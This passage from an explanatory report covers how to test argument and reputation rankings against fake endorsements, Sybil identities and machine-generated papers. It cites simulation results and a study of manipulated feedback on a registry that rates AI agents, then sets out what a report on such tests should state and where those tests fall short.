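In Prost's simulations of three types of account, each fake endorsement from a ring of colluding authors raised the percentile of the account's recognition by 0.49 to 1.56 points. Each fake endorsement from a low-trust fake identity raised it by 0.25 to 0.91 points, and each machine-generated paper by 0.15 to 0.53. Newcomers gained most because they had the least evidence of their own. Claims with few supporters are similarly the easiest to move in PageRank, so a tester should start with them. When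 Prost ranked accounts by recognition alone, every simulated attack raised the account's rank, by up to 59 points.

Real data can show how much manipulation has already occurred. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a public registry where users rate AI agents. Among agents on the Ethereum network that offered a working service, 81% had feedback that the researchers flagged as coming from Sybils. For agents with both flagged and ordinary feedback, removing the flagged feedback lowered the median score by 15.9 points. Removal tests like this miss undetected Sybils and count honest feedback as manipulation if it is wrongly flagged.

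### What a report should state

Anyone who publishes a claim about such a ranking should state:

- who could add nodes and edges, at what cost, and which nodes were fixed
- the scoring rule with all its settings, and the program or model that drew the edges
- the number and type of copies in each test, who wrote them, and whether the writer could see the scores
- every measure for every test, including the controls and the changes on a graph that nobody manipulated
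- the attacks that nobody tried

If the report also compares the ranking with an outcome, it should state whether the ranking could have influenced that outcome. Prost simulated readers who endorsed papers at random. When success meant that a paper later gained recognition, these readers did slightly better than careful ones, because each endorsement made its paper more visible. When Prost instead compared a paper's recognition with the recognition expected from its number of independent readers, careful endorsers gained 1.3% of their stake per endorsement and random ones lost 1.3%. Later citations or clicks are therefore weak evidence of a ranking's quality when the ranking determines what people see.

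A ranking can pass these tests and still put a false argument first. Its scores also ignore objections that nobody has posted, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge for GRASP. The top claim may not have the best support either, because a rule can ignore copies perfectly and still give a trivial fact the same weight as a decisive one. Pieces of evidence that share an undiscovered source will look independent in every test.

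A ranking that passes a test with a fixed set of copies may still fail against a manipulator who adapts to the filter. A mathematical bound covers every attack its assumptions allow, as long as those assumptions hold. In the river example, the PageRank result shows only that P ranks first among the ten arguments posted so far, and that two more supporters for L, whether genuine or copied, would put L ahead.
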